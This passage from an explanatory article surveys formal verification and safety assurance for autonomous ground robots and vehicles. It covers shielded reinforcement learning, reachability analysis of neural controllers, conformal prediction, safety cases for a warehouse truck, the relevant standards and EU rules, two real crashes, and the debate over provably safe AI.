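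Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. On such a route, the monitor has to come from a model for passive friendly safety, so that it intervenes while the robot can still stop somewhere harmless. The waypoint model has a related problem, because a plan can set a minimum speed as well as a maximum. If the car brakes hard just before a waypoint with a minimum speed, it may arrive too slowly and violate the property that the theorem was meant to guarantee.

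*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a less abrupt response than braking. Its monitor checks short-term and long-term safety separately. If only long-term safety fails, the car may keep driving while a fallback controller steers it back to a state that is safe in the long term. In a racing simulator, a car using this method followed its path while avoiding obstacles and the edge of the track. However, the fallback controller plans ahead using a model of the car's motion, so it is harder to verify than a command to brake, and errors in that model can also make it steer wrongly.

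## Robots with neural-network controllers and learned perception

A runtime monitor checks only the controller's commands, so the controller can be a neural network. The network calculates steering commands from its inputs using many numerical weights set during training. Nobody wrote down its steering rule, so there is no short program to prove correct, as there was in SAMS. Some researchers leave the network unverified and let it choose only actions that have been proved safe. Others verify the trained network together with the vehicle's motion. With either approach, the robot must also detect obstacles, often using another network.

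### Learning inside a proved safe set

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer actions that earn high rewards. An ordinary learner finds out that collisions are bad by colliding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* introduced a "shield", which corrects the learner's action only if it would violate a given specification. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, took the specification from a hybrid-system proof in KeYmaera X. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

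1. Use the model monitor to check whether the last movement fits the verified model.
2. If it does, remove every action that the controller monitor would reject, and let the learner choose among the rest.
3. If it does not, let the learner choose any action.
4. Carry out the action and update the learner with the reward.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the surroundings always behave as the model allows, the robot stays safe at every step during and after training. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, because it relies only on each action having passed the monitor.

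They tested the algorithm in a simple simulation of a car that follows another without hitting it or losing it. After training, they started the car from each of 12,848 states in which it could still avoid a collision. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to safe actions | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

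The restricted learner never crashed, but it lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer note that it learned steady following from more states than the unrestricted learner, though both did so from fewer than 4%. They used a very basic learning method, so a better one might well have followed more successfully. The proof guarantees safety regardless of the learner's skill, but it doesn't ensure that the learner drives well.

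### When the model is wrong

The monitors from ModelPlex and VeriPhy brake when they detect a mismatch with the model, whereas Fulton and Platzer's algorithm stops restricting the robot's actions. Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction because the list of safe actions comes from the model and may be wrong if the model is. On ice, for example, the list might permit only braking when steering is the only way to avoid a collision. But the theorem doesn't cover anything the robot does after a mismatch, and an untrained learner could accelerate.

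In a second experiment, the simulator moved the two cars slightly closer together with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model does not allow. The restricted learner then crashed from between 3 and 7 of the starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while the unrestricted learner crashed from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to situations that fit the model. With the largest disturbances, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

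These disturbances were brief, and the model was correct again afterwards. A lasting error, such as worn brakes, could make the model monitor fail at almost every step, leaving the learner unrestricted most of the time. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a highway simulator whose physics differed from their model so often that the full check would have switched off the shield in most situations. They instead checked only whether the car was still in a state from which the verified controller could avoid a collision. This kept the shield on, but the looser check does not detect every departure from the model.

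Their model is more demanding than the 2018 one because the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time. The reaction time and braking strength of the network's own car can also vary within limits. The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They trained it in the simulator's usual traffic, where cars rarely brake hard. They then tested it behind a car that made an emergency stop, with the brakes of the network's car at the weakest strength the model permits. Without protection, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

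Prebet and colleagues then protected the same network in two ways. One version braked whenever the monitor rejected a command, and the other took the network's highest-rated action among those the monitor accepted. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs. This is strong evidence that a proved safe set can protect a badly trained network, at least on a single lane where the car knows the position and speed of the car in front.

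### Reachability analysis

A shield has to intervene while the vehicle drives. Verification can show beforehand whether the network needs one. Reachability analysis is the usual method. It follows a whole set of possible positions and speeds through time instead of a single simulated drive:

1. Start with a set of states, such as every position within a strip half a centimetre wide.
2. Calculate a set that contains every sensor reading possible from those states.
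3. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could give for those readings.
4. Use the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in at the next decision.
5. Repeat until the time limit. If no set touches a wall, no run within that time can hit one.

The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones, and the excess accumulates with each step. If each step makes the set 5% wider than necessary, a strip 0.5 cm wide grows to about 15 cm after 70 steps (seven seconds at ten decisions a second), even if the real uncertainty has not grown. The analysis can then report a possible collision that could never happen. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but each piece needs its own analysis.

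### The racing-car study

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) applied reachability analysis to a one-tenth-scale car. The car drove along a corridor and round a right-angled corner at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network received the laser distances directly and chose the steering angle, while the throttle stayed constant. The property to verify was that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds.

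The laser scanner produces 1,081 rays, but the team gave the networks only 21, 41 or 61 of them. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The team trained the networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and checked them with the tool Verisig. The times in the table are averages for one small piece of the starting strip.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Laser rays | Networks verified | Time per piece |
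|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 69 min |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 79 to 144 min |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 63 to 99 min |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, apart from 2 of 100 pieces | 199 min |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

Each strip had 40 or 100 pieces, so a network with 21 rays took roughly 42 to 115 hours of processor time in total. The network with 41 rays took more than 13 days, and the checks of two pieces had not finished after 24 hours each, so that network is verified for only 98% of its starting strip. Ivanov and colleagues give the limit as about 250 neurons and 40 rays, but no single network reached both.

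Analyzing the network took only about 10% of the checking time. Most of the rest was spent analyzing the laser and the car's motion. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near the corner might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays, so faster network verification alone wouldn't make a full scan manageable.

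### Verified driving and real driving

The team then drove the real car with all twelve 21-ray networks, ten times each in two versions of the same corridor. In one version they covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the other they left them uncovered. Adding up their results for the verified and unverified networks gives these totals:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
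|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the covered corridor, the verified networks succeeded in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, so the totals don't support Ivanov and colleagues' claim that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. The training algorithm made a much bigger difference. With the surfaces uncovered, the networks trained with TD3 succeeded in 54 of 60 runs and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60, and one of the verified DDPG networks crashed in all ten of its runs.

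The crashes don't contradict the proofs, because the model leaves out a fault of the real scanner. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner reports open space in that direction. The team produced similar crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner, but could not train a network that handled the missing rays. For this car, an accurate model of the scanner's faults would have been more useful than a larger verified network.

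### Using a hybrid-system proof as the network's specification

Seven seconds is a short guarantee for a vehicle that drives all day. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit by reusing a proof about the vehicle. The proof supplies an invariant, here that the vehicle can still stop in time, and a controller monitor. The network then has to meet one condition:

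invariant → controller monitor

The network's command must pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the next state also satisfies the invariant, and so does every later state, however long the trip. The verifier does not need the equations of motion because the earlier proof already accounts for them.

When the example robot from the distance proofs drives at 1 m/s towards a wall 0.56 m away, the monitor accepts any acceleration up to about 0.19 m/s². A network that commands 0.3 m/s² at that speed and distance fails the check, even if no test drive ever reaches that state.

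The condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the simplified problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible failure, the tool checks it against the exact formula. The tool can also list every region of inputs where the network is unsafe.

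Researchers used a verification tool to check a neural-network controller for a car following another that drives at constant speed. The network, which had four layers of 64 neurons, gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, which the tool found in 87 seconds. The researchers trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the tool proved in 124 seconds that the network was safe except when the cars were almost touching. The researchers suggest emergency braking as a backup for that case.

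For comparison, four reachability tools were given 0.009% of the same states. Only one returned a result, and after 711 seconds it had shown that the car was safe for a tenth of a second. The comparison leaves out the human work of finding the invariant and proving the vehicle model, but an engineer has to do that only once, however often the network changes.

The largest network they checked had 270 neurons and advised pilots on avoiding other aircraft. It passed for two of the eight possible previous instructions to the pilot and failed for the other six. Other verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they check only tiny neighbourhoods around individual inputs.

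Prebet and colleagues used the same method on their highway car. After the first network did badly behind a braking car, they trained a smaller one, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic that braked hard more often. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but verification, which took 1.9 hours, found 11,059 regions of inputs with unsafe commands. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

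Some of the errors they found were in the simulator. Its standard "brake" command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up towards 15 m/s when the network brakes. They had to train with a different setting to get a command that always slows the car. In up to 181 cases, the simulated car crashed despite braking fully, which contradicted the proof. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used shorter time steps.

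### Ground robots in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of ground robots still verify small networks. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to drive between cylindrical obstacles using 20 laser distances. They limited the hidden layers to 26 neurons, fewer than in the racing-car networks, so that the verification tool could handle them. *ROVER* (2025) checks a learned controller that takes 24 laser points as input and chooses among only five turning rates at constant speed.

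He et al. calculate guaranteed limits on the network's speed and turning commands when every input can be slightly wrong. They then pick nine combinations of commands within those limits and simulate each for one control interval. They count a state as safe if none of the nine leads to a collision. As they acknowledge, this proves only the limits on the commands, not that the robot avoids collisions. The check takes 2.5 seconds per state, which is too slow to use while driving.

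Their results also show that the percentage of safe states can be misleading. In simulation, 99.1% of states counted as safe, and the robot collided in 1.7% of runs. In 500 runs with a real Clearpath Jackal robot, 99.2% of states counted as safe, but the robot collided in 8% of runs. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of states counted as safe, because a robot is usually well clear of obstacles until shortly before it hits one.

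Researchers are also training the safety filter. A control barrier function gives each state a number that is positive as long as the robot is safe, and the filter changes any command that would make the number fall too quickly. For a robot driving straight at a wall, the function could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, s²/2b, where s is speed and b is braking deceleration. For more complicated motion, a neural network can learn the function, but someone then has to verify it. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) verifies a learned function for limited ranges of speed, distance and obstacle size, and applies it to new obstacles without retraining. The method was tested on a point mass and two aircraft, so the results are not yet evidence about wheeled robots, which can't move sideways.

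### Errors in measured positions

The classical proofs allow a position to be wrong by up to a fixed limit Δp. A network that estimates positions from images has no such guaranteed limit, so researchers increasingly use conformal prediction to calculate a statistical one:

1. Run the network on n recorded scenes where the correct answer is known, and measure its error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
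3. For a permitted failure probability α, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scenes and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest.

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors in old scenes to set a limit on its error in a new one. With 99 old scenes, the limit can be set at the 95th smallest error. If the new scene is the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 95 of those are within the limit. The new error therefore has a probability of at least 95% of being within the limit. This guarantee holds for any network, however large. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses such a limit to enlarge each detected obstacle, and *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, uses one for predictions of where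 obstacles will move.

The calculation requires the old and new scenes to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scenes recorded in a bright corridor are not exchangeable with scenes from the same corridor at night. The 95% is an average over all the sets of scenes the team might have recorded. If the scenes are independent, about one in twenty sets of 99 scenes gives a limit that covers less than 91% of new scenes.

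A robot also makes many decisions on one drive. *Safe-Ballbot* points out that the basic guarantee applies to one time step, and that limiting the chance of failure to α over N steps requires a limit of α/N at each step. With α at 5%, one step needs at least 19 recorded examples and 70 steps need at least 1,399. A robot that makes 72,000 decisions an hour would need about 1.44 million examples for a 95% guarantee over the hour.

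In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) lessen this problem by recording whole drives and calculating limits that hold throughout a drive. They set separate limits for different regions of position and speed, because a camera image may blur only at high speed. Reachability analysis then uses these limits in place of a model of the sensor. On a racing car of the same scale as the one Ivanov and colleagues used, this approach produced much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method. The guarantee applies to a fixed controller, so an engineer who changes the controller has to record new drives.

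### People the robot does not detect

An error limit helps only if the robot has detected the obstacle, and a monitor cannot raise an alarm about a person the detector has missed. *SCORE* (2026), a paper on flying robots, therefore limits its guarantee to obstacles that are in view, in range and not hidden. It states that conformal prediction cannot certify obstacles the robot has not perceived, and calls this "a property of the theorem rather than a fixable gap".

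Calibration can account for missed obstacles by treating each miss as an infinitely large error. If the detector misses 6 of 99 people, the 95th smallest error is infinite, so no finite safety margin gives 95% coverage. The small robot used to test VeriPhy would probably have this problem, since its laser detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. This kind of calibration measures how often the detector works in similar scenes and cannot show whether it has missed someone in the current one.

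The guarantees available for learned perception differ in what they cover and what they assume.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness proof | The output for one image stays within limits if the image changes slightly | The original output was correct, and real changes are as small as the permitted ones |
| Verification with simulated images | All runs of the vehicle, controller and image model are safe | The image model produces what the real camera would |
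| Conformal error limit | The error is within the limit with a stated probability | New scenes are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the robot has detected the obstacle |
| Measured detection rate | The detector misses at most a certain share of people, with a stated confidence | The test scenes are representative, and someone knows who was really there |

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) gives robustness proofs for a network that locates marked points on an object in an image. It notes that few studies of complete control systems handle camera images directly, because an image contains many more values than a position or speed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and its surroundings with a learned substitute. Its procedure first searches for failures by simulating many samples, then applies reachability analysis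 to the remaining starting states. Geng and colleagues question whether such substitutes represent the real surroundings accurately enough, which can't be established by a proof about the substitute.

Measured detection rates are the most direct evidence of how often a detector misses people, but they require a lot of data. If a detector finds all of 3,000 people in independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in 1,000. Testing it on 3,000 video frames of the same person gives much weaker evidence, because a detector that fails on dark clothing may fail in every frame.

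The distance proofs require a maximum detection time rather than a detection rate. Suppose an engineer could guarantee that the detector finds an approaching person within 0.3 seconds of when they come into range. Adding this delay to the example robot's 0.05-second reaction time would increase the distance for passive safety from 1.70 m to 3.02 m, and the existing theorem would supply the rest of the proof. None of these methods guarantees such a limit for every person.

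## Using the proof in a safety argument

A collision-avoidance theorem cannot establish on its own that a robot is safe, because nobody can guarantee that the robot detects every person in time. Engineers therefore combine the proof with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into narrower claims until a test, a proof or a document can support each one. An assessor independent of the developer then looks for gaps in the argument.

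### A short safety case for a warehouse truck

Suppose a driverless truck carries boxes along aisles where people also walk. The top claim might be: "The truck does not seriously injure anyone in aisles 1 to 12 of this warehouse while carrying up to 200 kg." It names the aisles and the load because the evidence comes from those aisles and that load. It needs at least four sub-claims:

1. The truck never touches a person while it is moving.
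2. A person who walks into the stopped truck suffers no serious injury.
3. The load stays on the truck, even under full braking.
4. Anyone nearby can stop the truck by hand.

A theorem about passive safety supports only the claim that the truck never touches a person while moving. It also makes the claim about the load more important, because the verified controller responds to danger by braking as hard as it can, which could throw a box off the truck.

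The truck drives at 1 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s². The proof assumes that it brakes at 1 m/s² or more, that it reacts within 0.2 seconds, and that nobody it meets moves faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. With these values, the passive safety formula gives a distance of 3.18 m, and the truck must not accelerate if anyone is closer than that.

None of the theorems from 2017 fits this truck exactly. Theorem 7 allows for brakes whose strength varies, and Theorem 9 allows for people who change direction at any moment, but Mitsch and colleagues proved them separately. The manufacturer would have to prove a model that combines the two and give the assessor the file that KeYmaera X checked.

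The theorem supports the sub-claim only if all its assumptions hold in this warehouse. Each assumption needs evidence and someone responsible for supplying it.

| Assumption | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck brakes at 1 m/s² or more | Stopping tests with the heaviest load, worn brakes and the slipperiest floor on the route, repeated at fixed intervals | The manufacturer for the truck, the warehouse operator for the floor |
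| It reacts within 0.2 seconds | Model checking of the message timing, and measured delays in the scanner and brakes | The manufacturer, with data from its suppliers |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Measured walking speeds, a rule against running, and barriers that keep out forklifts and bicycles | The operator |
| The truck detects everyone within 3.18 m | Tests with different clothing and postures, near shiny surfaces and at the ends of racks | The scanner manufacturer for the device, the integrator for its position on the truck |
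| The code makes only decisions that the model allows | A proof about the code or a verified runtime monitor, plus evidence about rounding and the compiler | The software developer |
| The installed truck has the verified software, the right settings and the right outline, including the load | A comparison of the installed version and settings with the proof file, and trial stops in each aisle | The integrator, the company that installs the truck |

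The warehouse operator has to supply much of this evidence but will probably never read the proof, so the manufacturer needs to translate its symbols into instructions. For example, "V = 1.6 m/s" becomes "no running, no bicycles and no forklifts in aisles 1 to 12".

An assessor will also want evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem. Autonomy and Verification published an example, part of a larger safety case, about a separate function that stops a robot before a collision. The evidence listed includes an independent design and check of that function, calculated failure rates, a safe response to power loss, and complete functional tests of the sensor and actuator. It also includes an analysis showing that the worst possible impact, plus a margin, has less energy than the level the hazard analysis found unsafe. The low impact energy would still protect people if one of the theorem's assumptions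 failed. The list also includes regular "proof testing", which means testing the equipment at intervals and is unrelated to mathematical proof.

### When the floor tests show weaker brakes

On dry concrete, the truck stops from 1 m/s within 0.50 m of the point where its brakes take hold, as the proof assumes. Near the loading door, where rain blows in, the longest of 20 stops is 0.71 m, which corresponds to braking at only 0.7 m/s².

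The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the floor near the door. Suppose a person is 3.18 m away and walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s when the truck starts to accelerate. After 0.2 seconds the truck is moving at 1.2 m/s and begins to brake. About 1.1 seconds later it hits the person at 0.44 m/s. If the truck and its load weigh 300 kg, their kinetic energy is then about 28 joules, compared with 150 joules at 1 m/s. Whether 28 joules can injure someone depends on the truck's shape and where it hits them, so the assessor would need separate evidence of the injury risk.

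The braking strength b is a symbol in the theorem, so the engineer can enter a lower value without a new proof. With 0.7 m/s², the required distance rises to 4.31 m. But the weakest of 20 stops isn't a guaranteed minimum. If the stops are independent and conditions stay the same, 20 tests give 95% confidence only that at most about 14% of future stops will be weaker than the weakest one tested. The engineer might therefore assume 0.6 m/s², which raises the distance to 4.94 m, and ask the operator to retest the brakes after heavy rain.

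A longer distance also affects other rows of the table. The detection tests covered people up to 3.18 m away, so the team would have to repeat them at 4.94 m, where the scanner might not be reliable. It may be easier to limit the truck to 0.61 m/s near the door, because at that speed 3.18 m is enough even if the truck brakes at only 0.6 m/s². The operator could also keep the rain out or change the route. In each case, the integrator has to check that the change was made in the truck's settings as well as the safety case.

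### Following the proof down to the machine code

An assessor learns very little from a certificate that the developers "used formal methods". *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter about IEC 61508, gives the example of a summer intern who proves that a design meets its requirements and uses the work for a university course. The company could then claim that it had used formal methods, even if the requirements left out a dangerous situation, the intern misused the prover, the engineers changed the design afterwards, or the compiler was faulty.

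The chapter proposes that developers demonstrate a series of specific steps instead. For a ground robot, they might look like this:

| Step | What the developer has to show | An example from ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They are precise and consistent, and exclude every danger that their language can express | The formula for passive safety |
| Design | It fulfils the requirements | The KeYmaera X proofs about hybrid programs |
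| Source code | It fulfils the design | The Isabelle proofs for 29 of the 39 SAMS functions |
| Machine code | It does the same as the source code | The verified CakeML compiler in VeriPhy |
| Run-time errors | They cannot cause a dangerous failure | The SAMS proofs about memory and division by zero, with tests for numbers too large or small to store |

VeriPhy comes closest to covering the whole series for one robot, although that robot was small and drove in a straight line. The SAMS and KeYmaera X proofs don't form a single chain, because they make different assumptions about the vehicle's speed during the reaction time.

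The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (technical specification TS 61508-3-2, 2024) calls such a step an "assurance point", which it defines as two pieces of software or documentation and a provable property that connects them. For example, the two pieces could be a C function and its specification, and the property could be that the function meets the specification. An assessor can ask which two pieces each proof connects, and then look for pairs that nobody has connected.

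The IEC specification also states that some proofs are too long for an assessor to check in full. The proof of passive orientation safety has 173,989 steps, so the assessor has to rely on the prover and can spend the time checking the assumptions and definitions, which are much shorter.

### IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. Its part on software grades techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), with grades such as "recommended" and "highly recommended". According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, formal methods are highly recommended for the most critical software. An undated lecture slide, *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, lists the same grade for formal proofs at SIL 4 in "IEC 1508", an early name for the standard. Collision avoidance on factory vehicles usually needs only SIL 2, so a proof is an accepted option for the warehouse truck but hardly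 an obligation.

A proof can count towards several entries in these tables. Walter and colleagues report that the SAMS verification tool covered four of the six measures for software design and development: formal methods, computer-aided design tools, coding guidelines and structured programming. It did not cover defensive programming or modularisation. For software verification, the tool covered formal proof and static analysis (analysing code without running it). The certifier confirmed that the tool covered several measures, so a company has a practical reason to use a proof even when it doesn't have to.

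The IEC specification warns that software can fail while running even if its developers used the recommended methods. It therefore lists more specific techniques and the properties each can establish.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page in a database of standards, records that voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies the requirements for formal methods in every phase of development and refers to the 2024 specification. It also adds requirements for regression testing (testing again after a change) and for software tools that developers use offline, which probably include theorem provers. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists further changes, including more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those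 who check the work.

### ISO 3691-4

ISO 3691-4 is the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Its second edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), lists automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots as examples. It excludes public zones, or spaces open to people without specific training or instruction. A robot that drives among hospital visitors is therefore outside its scope, even if the same robot would be covered in a warehouse.

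Many of the standard's clauses correspond to rows in the assumption table. It sets requirements for braking, overspeed detection and the detection of people in the truck's path, and includes tests for detecting people. It also requires the manufacturer to specify suitable floor conditions. An annex sets out how to prepare the operating zone, because the zone's condition significantly affects safety. Both the standard and the theorem's assumptions therefore apply to the wet floor near the loading door.

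The standard's contents list has no clause on formal proof. The standard refers to ISO 13849 for the safety-related parts of the control system and does not list IEC 61508 among its required references. A manufacturer with a certificate like the one for SAMS would have to explain how that certificate relates to ISO 13849. The proof could support that explanation, but it probably would not replace the tests with people in the truck's path. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. The two positions are compatible because a test can reveal that the truck failed to detect a person, and a proof can cover speeds and distances that nobody tested.

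### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. In January 2026, several industry groups requested a partial delay (CECIMO, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). The starting date was unchanged in August, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland.

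According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, the regulation newly requires autonomous mobile machines to travel safely within a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. It also sets rules for a supervisor, a person who receives alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Neither rule requires a formal proof, but the manufacturer could use one to support the claim that the obstacle detection leaves the machine enough room to stop.

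A robot that recognises people with a neural network may have to meet further requirements. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and manufacturers worried about having to follow two sets of rules for one machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves these rules for machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write the detailed requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

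According to the Department for the Economy, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine is of a kind that requires an outside assessment. The second condition also covers machines whose manufacturer may skip that assessment by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its law. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives an autonomous anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people as examples of AI that affects safety. A manufacturer with such a system should first check whether Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists its product.

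AI that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient does not have a safety function under the European Union text. This may give manufacturers a legal reason to separate route planning from emergency stopping, as the SAMS team did for technical reasons. A learned planner could choose the route while a small verified program stops the truck. But the argument works only if the stopping function is good enough to keep a planner failure from endangering anyone.

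| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition current, third expected in early 2027 | Recommended, most strongly for the most critical software |
| ISO 3691-4 | Second edition, from 2023 | No clause in the contents list; a proof can supplement the required tests |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with the AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Neither required nor excluded by the 2026 changes |

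### Two crashes

A fatal accident with an automated car shows which failures a proof might have prevented. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car covers about 100 m in that time, far more than it needs to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an "other" object, and discarded her previous path each time. It was also designed to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

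A controller with a proof of passive safety would probably have braked in time. Such a controller needs an obstacle's position and top speed, but not its type or likely path, so the changing labels would not have mattered. The engineers would also have had to include the one-second delay in the reaction time ε, which would have added about 18 m to the required distance at 40 mph. However, a passively safe car can't drive normally on such a road. Even if it reacted instantly and braked at 7 m/s², at that speed it would need about 27 m between itself and any pedestrian who might walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, including people on the pavement. Developers predict where people will go partly so that cars don't have to keep such distances.

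The second accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 6 m. The proofs for passive safety would not have covered either the collision or the dragging. She entered the car's path more suddenly than a limit on walking speed allows for. When the car began to pull over, it was already touching her, but the theorem assumes that the robot starts clear of every obstacle. A safety case for such a car needs a separate claim about what it does after a collision.

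Two crashes cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Finding that out for warehouse trucks would require accident reports that record braking strength, reaction time and whether the truck had detected the person. An entry such as "robot struck worker" could describe a crash caused by a wrong formula, a wet floor or a missed detection, and a proof by itself can rule out only the wrong formula.

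### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want proofs like these for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification. The robot proofs have this structure. The equations of motion are the world model, passive safety is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier. Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that nobody can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees about the AI risks that matter most.

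David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* offers self-driving cars as a test case. The plan has three layers. Engineers estimate how often the sensors fail, as they already do for other hardware. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies the driving rules. Verified code, running on a verified operating-system kernel, blocks any command from the neural network that would break those rules. Manheim does not claim that this would solve AI safety in general or prevent other people from causing a crash.

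Simulated emergency stops by Prebet and colleagues have since given good support to the idea of blocking unsafe commands. In these simulations, a verified monitor kept a badly trained network from causing a crash. The choice of RSS is harder to defend. In 2021, before Manheim wrote, Crisafulli and colleagues found a false step in the RSS proof, and their repair covers only cars in one lane. Manheim had read the proof without working through it in detail, and pointed out that it had been accepted and that a large literature built on it. The episode is a reason to have proofs checked by machine and not to take a published proof on trust.

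In the comments on the same post, one critic objected that RSS is far too simple and that a car can crash on a slippery road even if its sensors work. Manheim answered that ordinary engineering analysis covers slippery roads. The warehouse example supports both positions. The wet floor invalidated the guarantee, and a brake test and a lower speed limit restored it, but somebody had to think of testing near the door. The critic also objected that the RSS paper assumes pedestrians follow its rules. Passive safety doesn't need that assumption because it allows people to move in any way up to a top speed, but the robot has to drive more slowly as a result.

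The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised a more difficult objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car has to recognise when it meets something unlike anything in its training data, and Dietterich believes that no method can guarantee this. He also doubted that anyone can predict how toddlers, kangaroos or riders of newly invented vehicles will move. Prediction is largely not a problem for the warehouse truck, because it needs only a top speed for whatever moves around it, and the operator can keep fast vehicles out of the aisles. The problem of recognising unfamiliar objects remains, however simple the warehouse is.

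Dietterich added that safety needs continuous maintenance, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat. The brake tests, speed rules and software settings in the assumption table all depend on people repeating their checks. If the warehouse dismisses the person who tests the brakes, the evidence behind the proof gets older even though the proof file stays the same.

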